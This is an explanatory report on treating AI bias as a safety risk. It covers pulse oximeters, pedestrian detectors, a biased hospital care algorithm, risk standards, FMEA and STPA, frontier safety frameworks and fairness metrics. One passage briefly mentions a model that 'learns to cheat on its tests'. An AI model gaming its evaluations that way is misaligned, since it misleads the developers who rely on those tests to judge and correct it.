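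The guidance is not binding, and in October 2026 it was still a draft. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is only a second-tier priority for fiscal year 2027. ISO had already published a new edition of its oximeter standard, *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), in April 2026. It requires a larger and more diverse group of test participants, lowers the maximum permitted error and makes manufacturers determine how much bias differs between levels of skin pigmentation. In June 2026, Medtronic, a large manufacturer, announced FDA clearance for an oximeter designed to work more consistently across skin tones, citing its own studies.

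The choice of measure matters as much as the number of participants. The older ISO standard relied on a single figure for overall error, which Martin and colleagues found barely reflected the gap in missed cases. They also think the FDA's draft is too lenient. At the oxygen levels they studied, it would accept a difference of 1.5 percentage points across a wide range of skin tones, about as large as the worst bias they found.

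### Pedestrian detection

Driverless cars and automatic emergency brakes rely on software to recognise people in the road, and a car may hit someone the software misses. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern labelled pedestrians in a large collection of American road images by skin tone. Standard detection models were about five percentage points less accurate for people with darker skin. Neither the time of day nor objects blocking the view explained the gap.

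*Bias Behind the Wheel* (2025), a more recent study by Xinyue Li and colleagues, found a much larger gap for age. It tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 images, and they missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. The detectors also showed significant gender differences at night. A 2023 version of the study reported that the detectors missed people with darker skin about 7.5 points more often than people with lighter skin, but the later version emphasizes age.

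Children are smaller and take up fewer pixels, which probably explains part of the age gap. This innocent explanation could matter a great deal in a discrimination case, but it makes no difference to safety because the car is just as dangerous to the child either way.

These tests do not show that biased software causes cars to hit more children or more dark-skinned people. The researchers tested detectors on still images, whereas a car's cameras capture a pedestrian in many successive frames, and the car may also have radar or laser sensors. Tests of whole cars are more informative, but they seldom compare demographic groups. A partial exception is a January 2025 test of emergency braking by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, which used a dummy in high-visibility clothing. Reflective strips like those on road workers' clothing made two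 of the three cars less likely to brake. Discrimination law does not protect road workers as a group, but they spend more time on foot near traffic than most people.

Several different faults can cause a detector to miss a pedestrian. In *AI Hazard Management*, Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023) point to biased training data, the formula the model optimises in training, and the measures developers use to judge it. They note that an older car safety standard ties hazards to malfunctions. This suits a broken brake better than a detector that works as its developers built it but still misses children. The car industry later added a standard for such cases, which covers the limits of a system's intended function as well as its breakdowns.

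### Bias as a hazard in medical devices

Medical-device manufacturers manage risk under ISO 14971, *Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), which defines harm much as Guide 51 does. Besides identifying hazards and estimating the risk, the manufacturer has to work out how someone could be exposed to each hazard.

For an oximeter used at home, the hazard could be a reading that is too high. The hazardous situation is that the patient sees 95%, doesn't seek care, and goes untreated for low oxygen. The harm could be organ damage or death. Dark skin pigment makes a falsely high reading more likely, so a manufacturer that estimates one probability for all patients will understate the risk to people with dark skin.

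Guide 34971, published in 2023 by the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) and the British Standards Institution (BSI), applies ISO 14971 to machine learning. It keeps the same process and adds examples of what can go wrong with a learned model, including bias, poor data, users who trust the model too much, and systems that keep changing after release. A manufacturer that follows the guide therefore looks for bias as a possible source of hazards, just as it would look for faulty wiring.

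Under this approach, a biased system can still be safe, because safety depends on whether the risk to each group is tolerable, while bias depends on how the groups compare. A scanner that misses a minor condition in 1% of men and 2% of women is biased but safe if doctors consider both rates tolerable. If it missed cancer in 30% of both groups, it would be unsafe but not biased in this respect. A manufacturer that only checks whether error rates are equal could miss this danger, and one that only checks average accuracy could miss a high risk to one group.

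Schnitzer and colleagues extend hazard management beyond injuries by defining a hazard as anything that prevents an AI system from performing its intended function, which can include fairness. If a CV-screening tool is meant to avoid discriminating by gender, then such discrimination is a product failure. This is a sensible way to organise the work, but it leaves the developer to decide what the intended function is, so a company that leaves fairness out does not have to treat discrimination as a hazard.

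### Can product-safety methods protect rights?

Under EU product-safety law, lawmakers set the goals and standards bodies fill in the technical details. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law, and then puts the CE mark on its product. According to Gornet and Maxwell, the AI Act is the first attempt to bring fundamental rights into this system.

Gornet and Maxwell object mainly to thresholds. A safety standard can state how much heat a fire door has to withstand, but a standard for discrimination would have to state how much discrimination to allow, which they consider legally unacceptable. A company that met the threshold could also declare its system "fair enough" and stop trying to improve it.

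Physical safety is easier to assess than fairness in hiring. Researchers can compare an oximeter's reading with a blood test and count the errors, but no comparable test can show whether an employer should have hired someone. The employer's past decisions may be biased, and people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about who deserved the job.

Another objection concerns who writes the standards. European standards bodies are private organisations in which industry has a lot of influence and the people affected by AI systems have little. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias*, argue that these bodies either settle disputed moral questions themselves, which they arguably have no mandate to do, or seek a consensus that may be impossible to reach. The resulting standard could be too vague to be useful or too rigid for the variety of systems it covers. In January 2025, the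 European Commission told the standards bodies to gather expertise on fundamental rights, which may improve the drafting but does not give them a democratic mandate.

The CE mark may also mislead people. Gornet and Maxwell point out that consumers often take it for a guarantee of quality, even though no public authority has to approve the product first. Some seriously defective breast implants carried the mark. A job applicant who sees it on a hiring tool could reasonably but wrongly conclude that somebody has confirmed the tool doesn't discriminate.

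These objections are strong, but they slightly overstate the contrast with ordinary safety. Guide 51 makes tolerable risk depend on society's values, so safety standards have always involved moral choices, such as how much to spend to prevent one more death. Still, people can usually agree on whether someone has been burned, whereas it can take a court to decide whether a rejection was discriminatory.

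The best reply is that product-safety methods are useful even if they cannot certify that a system respects rights. They make providers consider foreseeable harm before selling a system and keep records that others can examine later. Gornet and Maxwell accept much of this. They think standards can describe how to carry out an assessment, give companies a common vocabulary and require them to publish comparable results, as long as regulators and judges decide what is acceptable.

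Records are especially useful for investigating bias because the people affected seldom know enough to complain. If the provider has recorded which groups it tested and what it found, an investigator can start from those records. Davis and Schmidt make the related point that it is easier to criticise the EU for relying on standards than to find a better solution within its framework.

A company can fill in every form carefully and still choose the fairness measure that makes its product look best. The records are worth requiring because they show that the company looked for bias and what it decided. They do not show that the decision was lawful, so they give little reason to treat a complete file as a defence against a discrimination claim.

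### Bias in frontier AI safety

Governments and AI companies increasingly use "AI safety" for a narrower set of dangers. When the British government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models, it promised that the institute would explore risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. On 14 February 2025, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute now concentrates on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

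The United States made a similar change that June, when its AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center's priorities are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

Frontier safety frameworks set out which dangerous abilities AI companies test for and what the companies will do if a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a risk has to meet several tests, including that it could cause severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) and that the harm is sudden or impossible to remedy. Bias in hiring or lending is unlikely to meet either of these two tests, since it usually does its damage slowly and through many separate decisions.

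Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* focus on similar dangers. Developers test their models for bias and publish some of the results, but outside these frameworks. A bad score on a bias test therefore does not trigger the safeguards that a high score on a bioweapons test would.

The *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large group of experts with the backing of some 30 governments, has also changed how it treats bias. The 2025 edition had a section on bias, which it classed as a malfunction, alongside unreliability and loss of control. The 2026 edition focuses on emerging risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and has no separate section on bias.

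The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, went through a similar change during drafting. The first draft, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, meaning a risk from the most capable models that could spread widely through society. The final version of July 2025 specifies four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
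- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Under the code, providers of the most capable models must also consider whether their models pose systemic risks beyond the four it lists, including risks to fundamental rights, so discrimination can be covered. But they must always assess the four listed risks, whereas they have to assess discrimination only if they first identify it as a systemic risk.

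### Should the two fields be separate?

A good reason to separate bias from safety is that they need different skills and evidence. A specialist in pathogens can judge whether a model would help someone make a weapon, but probably knows little about employment law. Laws, courts and equality bodies already deal with bias, while few institutions were working on loss of control before the safety institutes existed. A small institute that took on every harm from AI might do all of its work badly.

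Severity is another reason, though a weaker one. A pandemic is worse than an unfair rejection, which the person may be able to appeal. But a widely used model can repeat the same unfair rejection a million times. A framework that covers only sudden disasters will miss harm that builds up slowly, even if the total is very large.

The case for joining the fields is that bias and other failures often have the same causes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design. Most unwanted bias fits that definition, although the paper listed fairness as a separate topic. A model that copies prejudice from its training data and one that learns to cheat on its tests have both learned something their developers did not want. Some of the same testing and monitoring can therefore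 help with both.

In *ASTRA*, a risk framework written for India, Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues (2026) treat bias as a safety risk. They count a risk as a safety risk if a new version of the AI could conceivably reduce it, and they use bias from skewed training data as a standard example. They also argue that Western lists of risks overlook caste, and that the serious dangers in India include systems that deny welfare to people who need it to live. Rights and safety are hard to separate in such cases, because someone who loses a food ration can starve.

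The test is easy to apply but gives some odd results. It excludes harm that a system's designers intend, so a landlord's screening tool designed to turn away families of a certain origin would not count as a safety risk. It may also exclude harm from a judge using an accurate score for the wrong purpose, because a new version of the system may not prevent that. The test therefore covers much of the unintended bias in models, but less of the bias that comes from how people use them.

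Some critics of frontier safety worry that talk of catastrophe distracts from existing harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. This is reassuring about public opinion, but it is weaker evidence about institutions, which have limited staff and budgets. The British institute did drop bias when it narrowed its remit.

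AI safety and AI fairness could share tools and incident reports while keeping their own specialists and their own limits on what is acceptable. Separating the two fields completely is dangerous because bias can cause physical harm as well as unfairness. If a medical chatbot gives worse emergency advice to people who write in a regional dialect, a safety team may leave the problem to the fairness team, which may assume that the safety team handles anything involving emergencies.

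## How are bias risks identified?

To identify a bias risk, an analyst has to explain how the bias could harm someone. The explanation links the source of the bias, the hazard it creates, the situation that exposes people to the hazard, and the resulting harm. Recording all four in a risk register shows what to test and where someone could intervene, which an entry that reads only "the model may be biased" does not.

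### The hospital algorithm

American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex health needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so many health systems use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used. Unusually for outside researchers, they could see the algorithm's inputs and scores, and what happened to the patients afterwards.

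The study covered 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients for its programme if they scored higher than 97% of the others, and asked doctors to consider anyone who scored higher than 55%. The researchers compared the health of black and white patients with the same score.

At the cut-off for automatic selection, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The share of selected patients who were black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

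The algorithm did not use race. Its developers trained it to predict each patient's medical costs for the next year, as a stand-in for how much care the patient would need. It predicted costs about equally well for black and white patients. But black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an algorithm that predicted costs accurately was bound to underestimate how ill black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including trouble getting to a clinic, less trust in doctors and discrimination.

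| Part of the chain | What the analyst asks | Answer for the hospital algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Source | What does the model learn from, and does it mean the same for everyone? | Cost stands in for illness, but equally ill black patients cost less |
| Hazard | What does the system get wrong, and for whom? | Black patients' scores are too low for how ill they are |
| Exposure | When does the error reach someone? | The hospital uses the scores to fill its programme |
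| Harm | What does that person lose? | A sick patient misses extra care and may get worse |

The evidence is weakest for the harm, because the study shows who missed out on the programme but not how much sicker they became as a result. The researchers ruled out a large effect of the programme, within the same year, on the health measures they used. Missing out on a service that hospitals widely consider effective is still enough to put the risk on the register.

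A good analysis would have caught the error at its source by checking whether cost reflects illness equally well for every group. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* now includes this question and uses this kind of algorithm as an example. The answer was available, since researchers had known for at least two decades that less money is spent on black patients with the same needs, although the question is easy to ask in hindsight and predicting cost was normal across the industry.

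The next chance to identify the bias was at the hazard stage. The hospital already had the records to compare the algorithm's scores with patients' later illness, which would have revealed the bias. A comparison with later costs would have revealed almost none of it.

The doctors could have corrected the scores at a later stage, but they did so only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random. An analyst who listed the doctors' judgement as a safeguard would have overestimated its effect.

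The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it tried predicting a mixture of health and cost instead of cost alone, which reduced the excess to 7,758.

Software may help find such errors. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a tool that identified the least biased of three possible labels using data from only 1,024 patients. People still had to record the patients' race, suspect that the label was the problem and supply the alternative labels.

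### What ISO/IEC ask for

*Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks*, which ISO and IEC published in 2024 as technical specification TS 12791, turns much of this analysis into requirements for machine-learning systems that sort things into categories or predict a number. Throughout development, organisations that follow it must identify whom bias could affect. This includes people who never use the system, such as those it makes decisions about and those whose data trained it, like chess players whose tournament games are used to develop an online chess program.

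Organisations must also consider at-risk groups in the data even if the data doesn't record who belongs to them. So the hospital algorithm's manufacturer could not have met the requirement by pointing out that the algorithm ignored race. At-risk groups can be combinations of other groups, such as older black women, and using a system can create groups that nobody foresaw.

Another requirement is to state the intended operating conditions, such as where the organisation will use the system and on whom. For speech recognition, these might include native and non-native speakers. All the patients in the hospital study had insurance, but a clinic with many uninsured patients would need a new analysis, because people who cannot pay for treatment may have very low costs however ill they are.

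ISO/IEC's rules on data come closest to addressing the hospital's error. They require organisations to document their data sources and, "where appropriate for the use case", to consider how labels that stand in for something unobservable could have unintended effects. The qualification is unfortunate, since a company that trusts its cost figures may decide that it doesn't need to consider this. The final draft of the ISO/IEC specification also warns against assuming that labels are high quality because people wrote them.

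A hospital that buys an algorithm cannot answer all these questions alone. The specification therefore requires providers to share, within legal limits, information about anything in the system that can affect unwanted bias, and to justify withholding any of it.

Finally, organisations have to document bias risks across design, development, deployment and use, and then assess and treat them. ISO/IEC recommend doing this together with general AI risk management under ISO/IEC 23894, which keeps bias risks from being recorded separately, where only an ethics team would see them. The specification covers what to consider in detail but gives less guidance on how to work out what could go wrong, for which safety engineers have methods.

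### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list each thing a system should do and work out how it could go wrong. Engineers have used FMEA since the 1940s, and later applied it to the space shuttle and nuclear power plants. The steps below apply the version in *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) to the hospital algorithm, using invented scores.

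1. List the system's functions. One is to rank patients by how much care they need.
2. Identify failure modes, the ways each function could go wrong. The algorithm could rank a very ill patient below a healthier one.
3. Describe the effect and score its severity from 1 to 10. The ill patient misses the programme and gets worse, which might score 8.
4. Find the cause and score how likely it is to occur. Cost understates black patients' illness whenever the hospital uses the algorithm, so this might score 9.
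5. List the checks that could reveal the failure and score them, with 10 for a failure that people are least likely to detect. The usual test against costs would miss this one, so it might score 9.
6. Multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number, and deal with the highest numbers first.

The result is 648 out of a possible 1,000. Late insurance records might score 5, 4 and 3, which gives only 60, so the team would work on the label first. The detection score is particularly useful for bias because it raises the priority of problems that the usual tests miss. However, multiplying the scores is crude, and a rare disaster can get the same number as a frequent nuisance.

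Whether the analyst finds the bias depends largely on how they word the function. An analyst who writes "rank patients by how much care they need" will find that the algorithm fails, while one who writes "predict next year's costs" will find that it works well and miss the bias. The developers would probably have chosen the second wording, since they built the algorithm to predict costs. It therefore helps to have someone from outside the team write the list of functions.

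### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) examines which people, organisations or software control each part of a system, and what information they get back. It does not assume that something has to break for a risk to arise. STPA is newer than FMEA, and engineers have used it in spaceflight, aviation and nuclear power.

The analyst first identifies the losses that the people involved want to avoid. For the hospital, these could include patients getting sicker, unequal treatment and wasted money. The analyst then describes the hazards that could lead to these losses, such as the programme giving a healthier patient priority over a sicker one.

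The next step is to draw the control structure. The manufacturer decides what the algorithm predicts, the hospital sets the cut-offs, the algorithm scores the patients, and doctors decide about the patients it refers. Information should also flow back. The manufacturer can learn what patients cost, but neither the manufacturer nor the hospital learns how ill the rejected patients were unless somebody arranges it.

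For each control action, the analyst asks how it could be unsafe:

- **Missing:** the algorithm does not refer a seriously ill patient.
- **Wrong:** the hospital sets a cut-off that fills the programme with healthier people.
- **Badly timed:** a score reaches the doctor after enrolment has closed.
- **Too short or too long:** the hospital removes a patient whose costs have fallen, although they fell because she could no longer get to the clinic.

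The last step is to explain why each unsafe action might happen. The algorithm fails to refer ill black patients because its developers assumed that cost reflects need. Checking predictions against costs then seems to confirm that the algorithm works, so the mistake can last for years. The analyst turns this explanation into a requirement, for example that the manufacturer must compare scores with illness, by race, before each release.

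FMEA could lead to the same requirement, but STPA makes the missing feedback easier to see. STPA also covers decisions made by managers and doctors, which an FMEA of the software alone would leave out. However, STPA is a larger analysis and needs cooperation from several organisations.

### Do these methods find social harms?

Rismani and colleagues tried both methods, without adapting them, on a system that generates images for artists. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate such systems. They then analysed how developers prepare the training data, how they combine the model with filters, and how artists use the result. Each method took the lead researcher 10 to 12 hours per stage.

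An FMEA of training data preparation identified 22 failure modes, 12 of which had clear social or ethical implications. One was that a filter for removing foreign words might also remove new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, so the system might serve artists from those groups badly. The researchers knew of no one who had raised this problem before. STPA also identified it, along with problems between teams. For example, the staff responsible for ethics might send their filtering requirements to the product team too late.

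This is encouraging for methods that engineers designed to prevent crashes and explosions. But the researchers did the analysis themselves, on one system. They did not compare it with simpler methods, such as a few hours of brainstorming with the same artists, which might have found many of the same problems.

An earlier study, *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022), interviewed 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of AI at six companies. The researchers explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. The interviewees liked the methods' structure because their own assessments were often improvised. They pointed out that FMEA does not prompt analysts to think about how people and the system interact, so analysts have to bring that knowledge themselves. They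 also wanted to know whether to score harm to the company or to the public.

Many liked that STPA begins with people and what they could lose. Others worried that a diagram of controllers and feedback would oversimplify society. The largest obstacle was that companies reward teams for launching products. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at".

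First impressions after five minutes are better evidence of a method's appeal than of how well it works. Rismani and colleagues also note that neither method can be used to decide whether a system should exist, a limit that more practice would not remove. For example, a list of failure modes does not address the objection that nobody should automate the classification of people by gender at all.

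### Risk chains and ready-made lists

Often one company develops a model, another runs the service and a third uses it, an arrangement that Matsumoto and Ema (2020) say is common in Japan. Their paper, *RCModel, a Risk Chain Model for Risk Reduction in AI Services*, proposes a method for this situation. The companies agree on a list of scenarios and choose the most serious. For each of these, they draw a line connecting the contributing factors in three layers: the AI system, the service provider and the user. They then look for points on the line where a safeguard would be effective and affordable, since not every point needs one.

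The paper's example is an invented company that uses AI to screen job applications. The top risk scenario is wrong predictions for people of a particular country, race, gender or age. The chain of risks begins with unbalanced training data and continues with predictions that nobody can explain, a provider that does not warn about known weaknesses, and recruiters who rely too much on the result. Possible safeguards include balancing the data, telling recruiters which groups the system tends to reject, and making clear who makes the final decision.

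The example shows how several organisations can share responsibility for one risk, but its chain misses the people a biased system would harm, the good applicants it rejects. The company judges the system by the share of applicants it passes who go on to receive an offer, and has too little data to measure how many good applicants it rejects. Balancing the numbers of men and women would not help either if past recruiters had judged women unfairly.

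Another approach starts from a list of known hazards. Schnitzer and colleagues compiled one from research papers, standards and other literature, similar to the list of dangers that European machinery law gives machine builders. They classify each hazard by when it arises, whether it concerns the AI system or its wider application, and what kind of treatment it needs. A model that has memorised its training data is a technical hazard, which developers can measure. Discrimination is socio-technical, so measuring it also takes human judgement. A developer's poor choice of model is procedural, and one remedy is to make the developer write down the reasons for the choice.

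A list is quick to use and helps a small team consider problems outside its own experience. However, it can only include problems that somebody has already written about. The first version also dealt mainly with deep neural networks, because its authors compiled it for a power-grid project. A team assessing a welfare system would have to add a good deal to it.

### What identification misses

All these methods depend on what the participants know, so they can easily miss biases unfamiliar to them, such as caste bias. A hiring tool could pass every test for sex and race and still rank Indian applicants lower because of surnames associated with a disadvantaged caste. The data would have no column for caste, and a team in California might not think to ask for one. An ethics specialist interviewed by Rismani and colleagues worried about "imposing an American lens" on products that people use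 worldwide.

ISO/IEC's rule about unlabelled groups helps only if someone can name the group. The best remedy is probably to ask people who live where the organisation will use the system. This takes time and money, and the organisation has to be willing to add risks to its register that its own experts had not considered.

Analysts can also miss harm that arises when every part of a system works as intended. In *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy), Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on the history of industrial disasters to argue that a good score on a bias test describes a component, whereas safety depends on the whole system, including the people and organisations around it.

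The hospital algorithm fits this argument because no part of the process had broken. The algorithm predicted costs accurately, the hospital applied its cut-offs, and the doctors reviewed the patients referred to them. But the doctors' prompts depended on the same biased scores, and successive safeguards may not help if they share a weakness. A team that checks each part separately should therefore also follow a few imaginary patients through the whole process, including some whom the algorithm would never refer.

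Developers can know that bias is a danger and still fail to identify it. According to Kroll and colleagues, the algorithm's developers were explicitly concerned about bias but did not realise that their choice of label was hiding it.

Some organisations carry out assessments for their own sake. Kroll and colleagues describe how a stress test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank. The bank's risk department responded by changing its model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, interest rates had risen and the bank collapsed. A company could do the same with bias, for example by redefining a group until the disparity disappears.

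The paper relies on famous disasters, so it cannot show how often organisations with the same bad habits avoid disaster. It also offers no simple solution. Some organisations appoint a person to argue against each decision, but experiments have found little effect when colleagues regard the objections as part of the procedure. Critics need access to information, protection from retaliation and real influence over the decision. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned about the danger of launching in cold weather, but the launch went ahead.

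## How is the size of a bias risk estimated?

Once an organisation has worked out how a bias could harm someone, it has to estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The estimate usually starts from a disparity, a measured difference between groups. But the disparity alone doesn't determine the risk, because a 15-point gap could do much more harm in hiring than in film recommendations.

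In an invented example, an employer uses a tool to screen CVs, and its recruiters read only the CVs that the tool advances. In one hiring round, 1,000 people from group A and 200 from group B apply. Of these, 300 from group A and 60 from group B are qualified. The tool advances 240 qualified and 70 unqualified applicants from group A, and 39 qualified and 14 unqualified applicants from group B.

### Measuring the disparity

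Four rates describe how the tool treats each group.

| Rate | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Everyone advanced ÷ all applicants | 310 ÷ 1,000 = 31% | 53 ÷ 200 = 26.5% |
| True positive rate | Qualified people advanced ÷ all qualified people | 240 ÷ 300 = 80% | 39 ÷ 60 = 65% |
| False positive rate | Unqualified people advanced ÷ all unqualified people | 70 ÷ 700 = 10% | 14 ÷ 140 = 10% |
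| Precision | Qualified people advanced ÷ everyone advanced | 240 ÷ 310 = 77.4% | 39 ÷ 53 = 73.6% |

A fairness metric compares one or more of these rates between groups. Demographic parity compares selection rates, which here differ by 4.5 points and have a ratio of 0.855. Equal opportunity compares true positive rates, which differ by 15 points. Equalised odds requires both the true positive rates and the false positive rates to match, and the tool fails it because the true positive rates differ. Predictive parity compares precision, which differs by 3.8 points.

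The tool looks much better on some of these metrics than on others. Its selection ratio of 0.855 is above the four-fifths level that American regulators use as a rough warning sign, yet it rejects 20% of qualified applicants in group A and 35% in group B. That 15-point gap among qualified applicants is only 4.5 points among all applicants, because only 30% of each group is qualified and the tool selects unqualified applicants at the same rate in both groups.

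To estimate a harm, the employer needs the metric that covers the people who suffer it. If the harm is that a good applicant loses the chance of a job, the metric is the true positive rate. For a system that picks out benefit claimants for fraud investigations, it is the false positive rate, because the system harms the innocent people it flags.

True positive rates are harder to obtain than selection rates. The employer knows whom the tool rejected but not which of them were qualified, so someone has to assess a random sample of the rejected CVs without seeing the tool's scores. If the assessors have the same bias as the tool, they will repeat its mistakes, and the measured gap between groups will be smaller than the real one. The employer also has to know each applicant's group, which many employers don't record.

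### How many people, and how certain?

If the tool had missed 20% of group B's qualified applicants, the same rate as in group A, it would have missed 12 people. It missed 21, so about nine extra people lost their chance in this round. A manager will probably find "nine people per round" easier to judge than a 15-point gap in true positive rates.

The figure of nine is uncertain because it rests on only 60 people. With a different 60, the tool might have missed 17 or 25. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, which for the gap between two rates is roughly:

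0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 300 + 0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 60)

The interval runs from about 2 to 28 points, or from 1 to 17 people. If the employer repeated the exercise over many similar rounds, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the true gap. The gap is therefore probably real, but the employer cannot tell whether it typically amounts to one person from group B per round or 17.

Nearly 90% of the variance in this estimate comes from group B. Testing four times as many people from group A would hardly narrow the interval, which would still run from about 3 to 27 points. Testing four times as many from group B would narrow it to between 7 and 23 points. The employer could test that many by combining several rounds, or the provider could pool results from several customers. Both options take time, and the error would continue to affect group B's applicants in the meantime.

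The choice of metric also affects how certain the estimate is. The 95% interval for the gap in selection rates runs from about −2 to 11 percentage points. Because that range includes zero, an employer that compared only selection rates could truthfully report that it had found no statistically significant difference.

Estimates are less certain for smaller groups. Suppose ten of the qualified applicants in group B are over 50, and the tool advances six of them. Their rate of 60% is 20 points below group A's, a larger gap than before, but the same formula gives an interval of about −11 to 51 points for the gap, and the formula is unreliable for so few people. The risk register should describe such a risk as unknown, because "not significant" is easy to misread as "low", and that mistake harms people in the smallest groups.

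A measured error rate of zero can also mislead. *Assessing Risks of Biases in Cognitive Decision Support Systems* (Lai, Oliveira and colleagues, 2020) reported that a face recognition system made no errors on Native American and Pacific Islander faces, but gave no margin of error. If a tool makes no mistakes on 20 people, its true error rate could still be as high as 14%.

### The probability of what?

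A risk needs a probability, and a probability has to refer to some event. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that the same system can look safe or dangerous depending on which event the assessor chooses. Taking the nine extra rejections at face value, the chance that the screening tool's bias costs someone an opportunity is:

- 0.75% for an applicant picked at random
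- 4.5% for an applicant from group B
- 15% for a qualified applicant from group B
- more than 99.9% for at least one person per round

All four figures are correct, so an employer that wants a low rating can report only the first. Gasiola and colleagues call this kind of choice "risk hacking" and recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. This would take the employer almost no extra work, because all four figures come from the same counts.

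Often there are no counts, for example before anyone has used the system. Frequentists, who base probability only on observed frequencies, would normally report an upper limit such as the 14% above for a harm nobody has observed. Gasiola and colleagues, a little unfairly, describe a frequentist who concludes that its probability is zero. That reasoning gives a company a reason not to record its applicants' ethnicity, because without those records it will never observe a gap between ethnic groups.

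A Bayesian would start with a prior estimate, perhaps based on gaps in similar tools, and update it as results come in. This gives an answer when data are scarce, though a provider may choose a prior that makes its tool look fairer than it is. The assessor must also decide how cautious to be, since the interval runs from one extra person wrongly rejected per round to 17.

Khlaaf raises the more basic difficulty that risk methods designed for hardware assume parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure. But software failures are systematic, meaning the same design fault produces the same failure whenever the conditions recur. If the screening tool wrongly rejects a CV today, it will probably reject the same CV tomorrow.

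The 35% miss rate is therefore the share of qualified applicants in group B whose CVs contain something the tool marks down, rather than a 35% chance that each of them faces with every application. Any one person's probability of being missed may be close to zero or close to one, and the employer would learn more from finding out what the tool marks down than from a more precise average.

### How bad is the harm?

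Severity is harder to measure than probability because harm to rights has no natural unit. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission said that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least not in money. Courts nevertheless put a monetary value on such harm when they award damages. In *Bindl v Commission*, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a man whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred abroad.

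Most methods for assessing effects on rights use ordered levels, such as low, medium, high and very high. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) bases its ratings on the United Nations' principles for business and human rights. It considers scale (how serious the harm is), scope (how widely the harm spreads and which groups it affects) and remediability (whether someone can put the harm right). It also considers likelihood, which combines how often the system causes the harm with how often people use the system for that task, so a rare error in a very common task can be a large risk.

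For the screening tool, scale depends on how many other employers the applicant could apply to. The harm is easy to remedy while the job is open, because a recruiter can reread the rejected CVs, but it is mostly irreversible once the employer fills the job.

Scope depends on how many employers use the tool. If 500 of them run similar rounds, the bias causes about 4,500 extra rejections. Some people will receive more than one of these rejections, so fewer people are harmed, but the average harm per person is greater.

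Suppose a qualified applicant from group B applies to five employers. If each uses a different tool with a 35% miss rate and the tools err independently, the chance that all five miss her is about 0.5%. If all five use the same tool with the same settings, and she sends the same CV, the chance is 35%. No employer could see these repeated misses from its own records, but the tool's provider could, which is a good reason to make the provider responsible for this part of the estimate.

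*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) uses the example of a tool that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. The paper's method estimates likelihood by weighing the factors that make harm more likely against the safeguards, and severity partly by how vulnerable the affected people and the system are. A balancing test is then used to decide whether the system is suitable. Keeping this test separate from the risk estimate is useful because an employer pleased with the time a tool saves may otherwise underestimate the harm.

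In May 2026, the European Commission published a longer method for research projects, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026). It includes separate questionnaires for researchers and for the experts who review their projects, along with examples and a worked case. The note is advice for people seeking EU research funding and is expressly not official EU guidance. Mantelero describes the method as aligned with the AI Act, which requires some organisations to carry out fundamental rights impact assessments.

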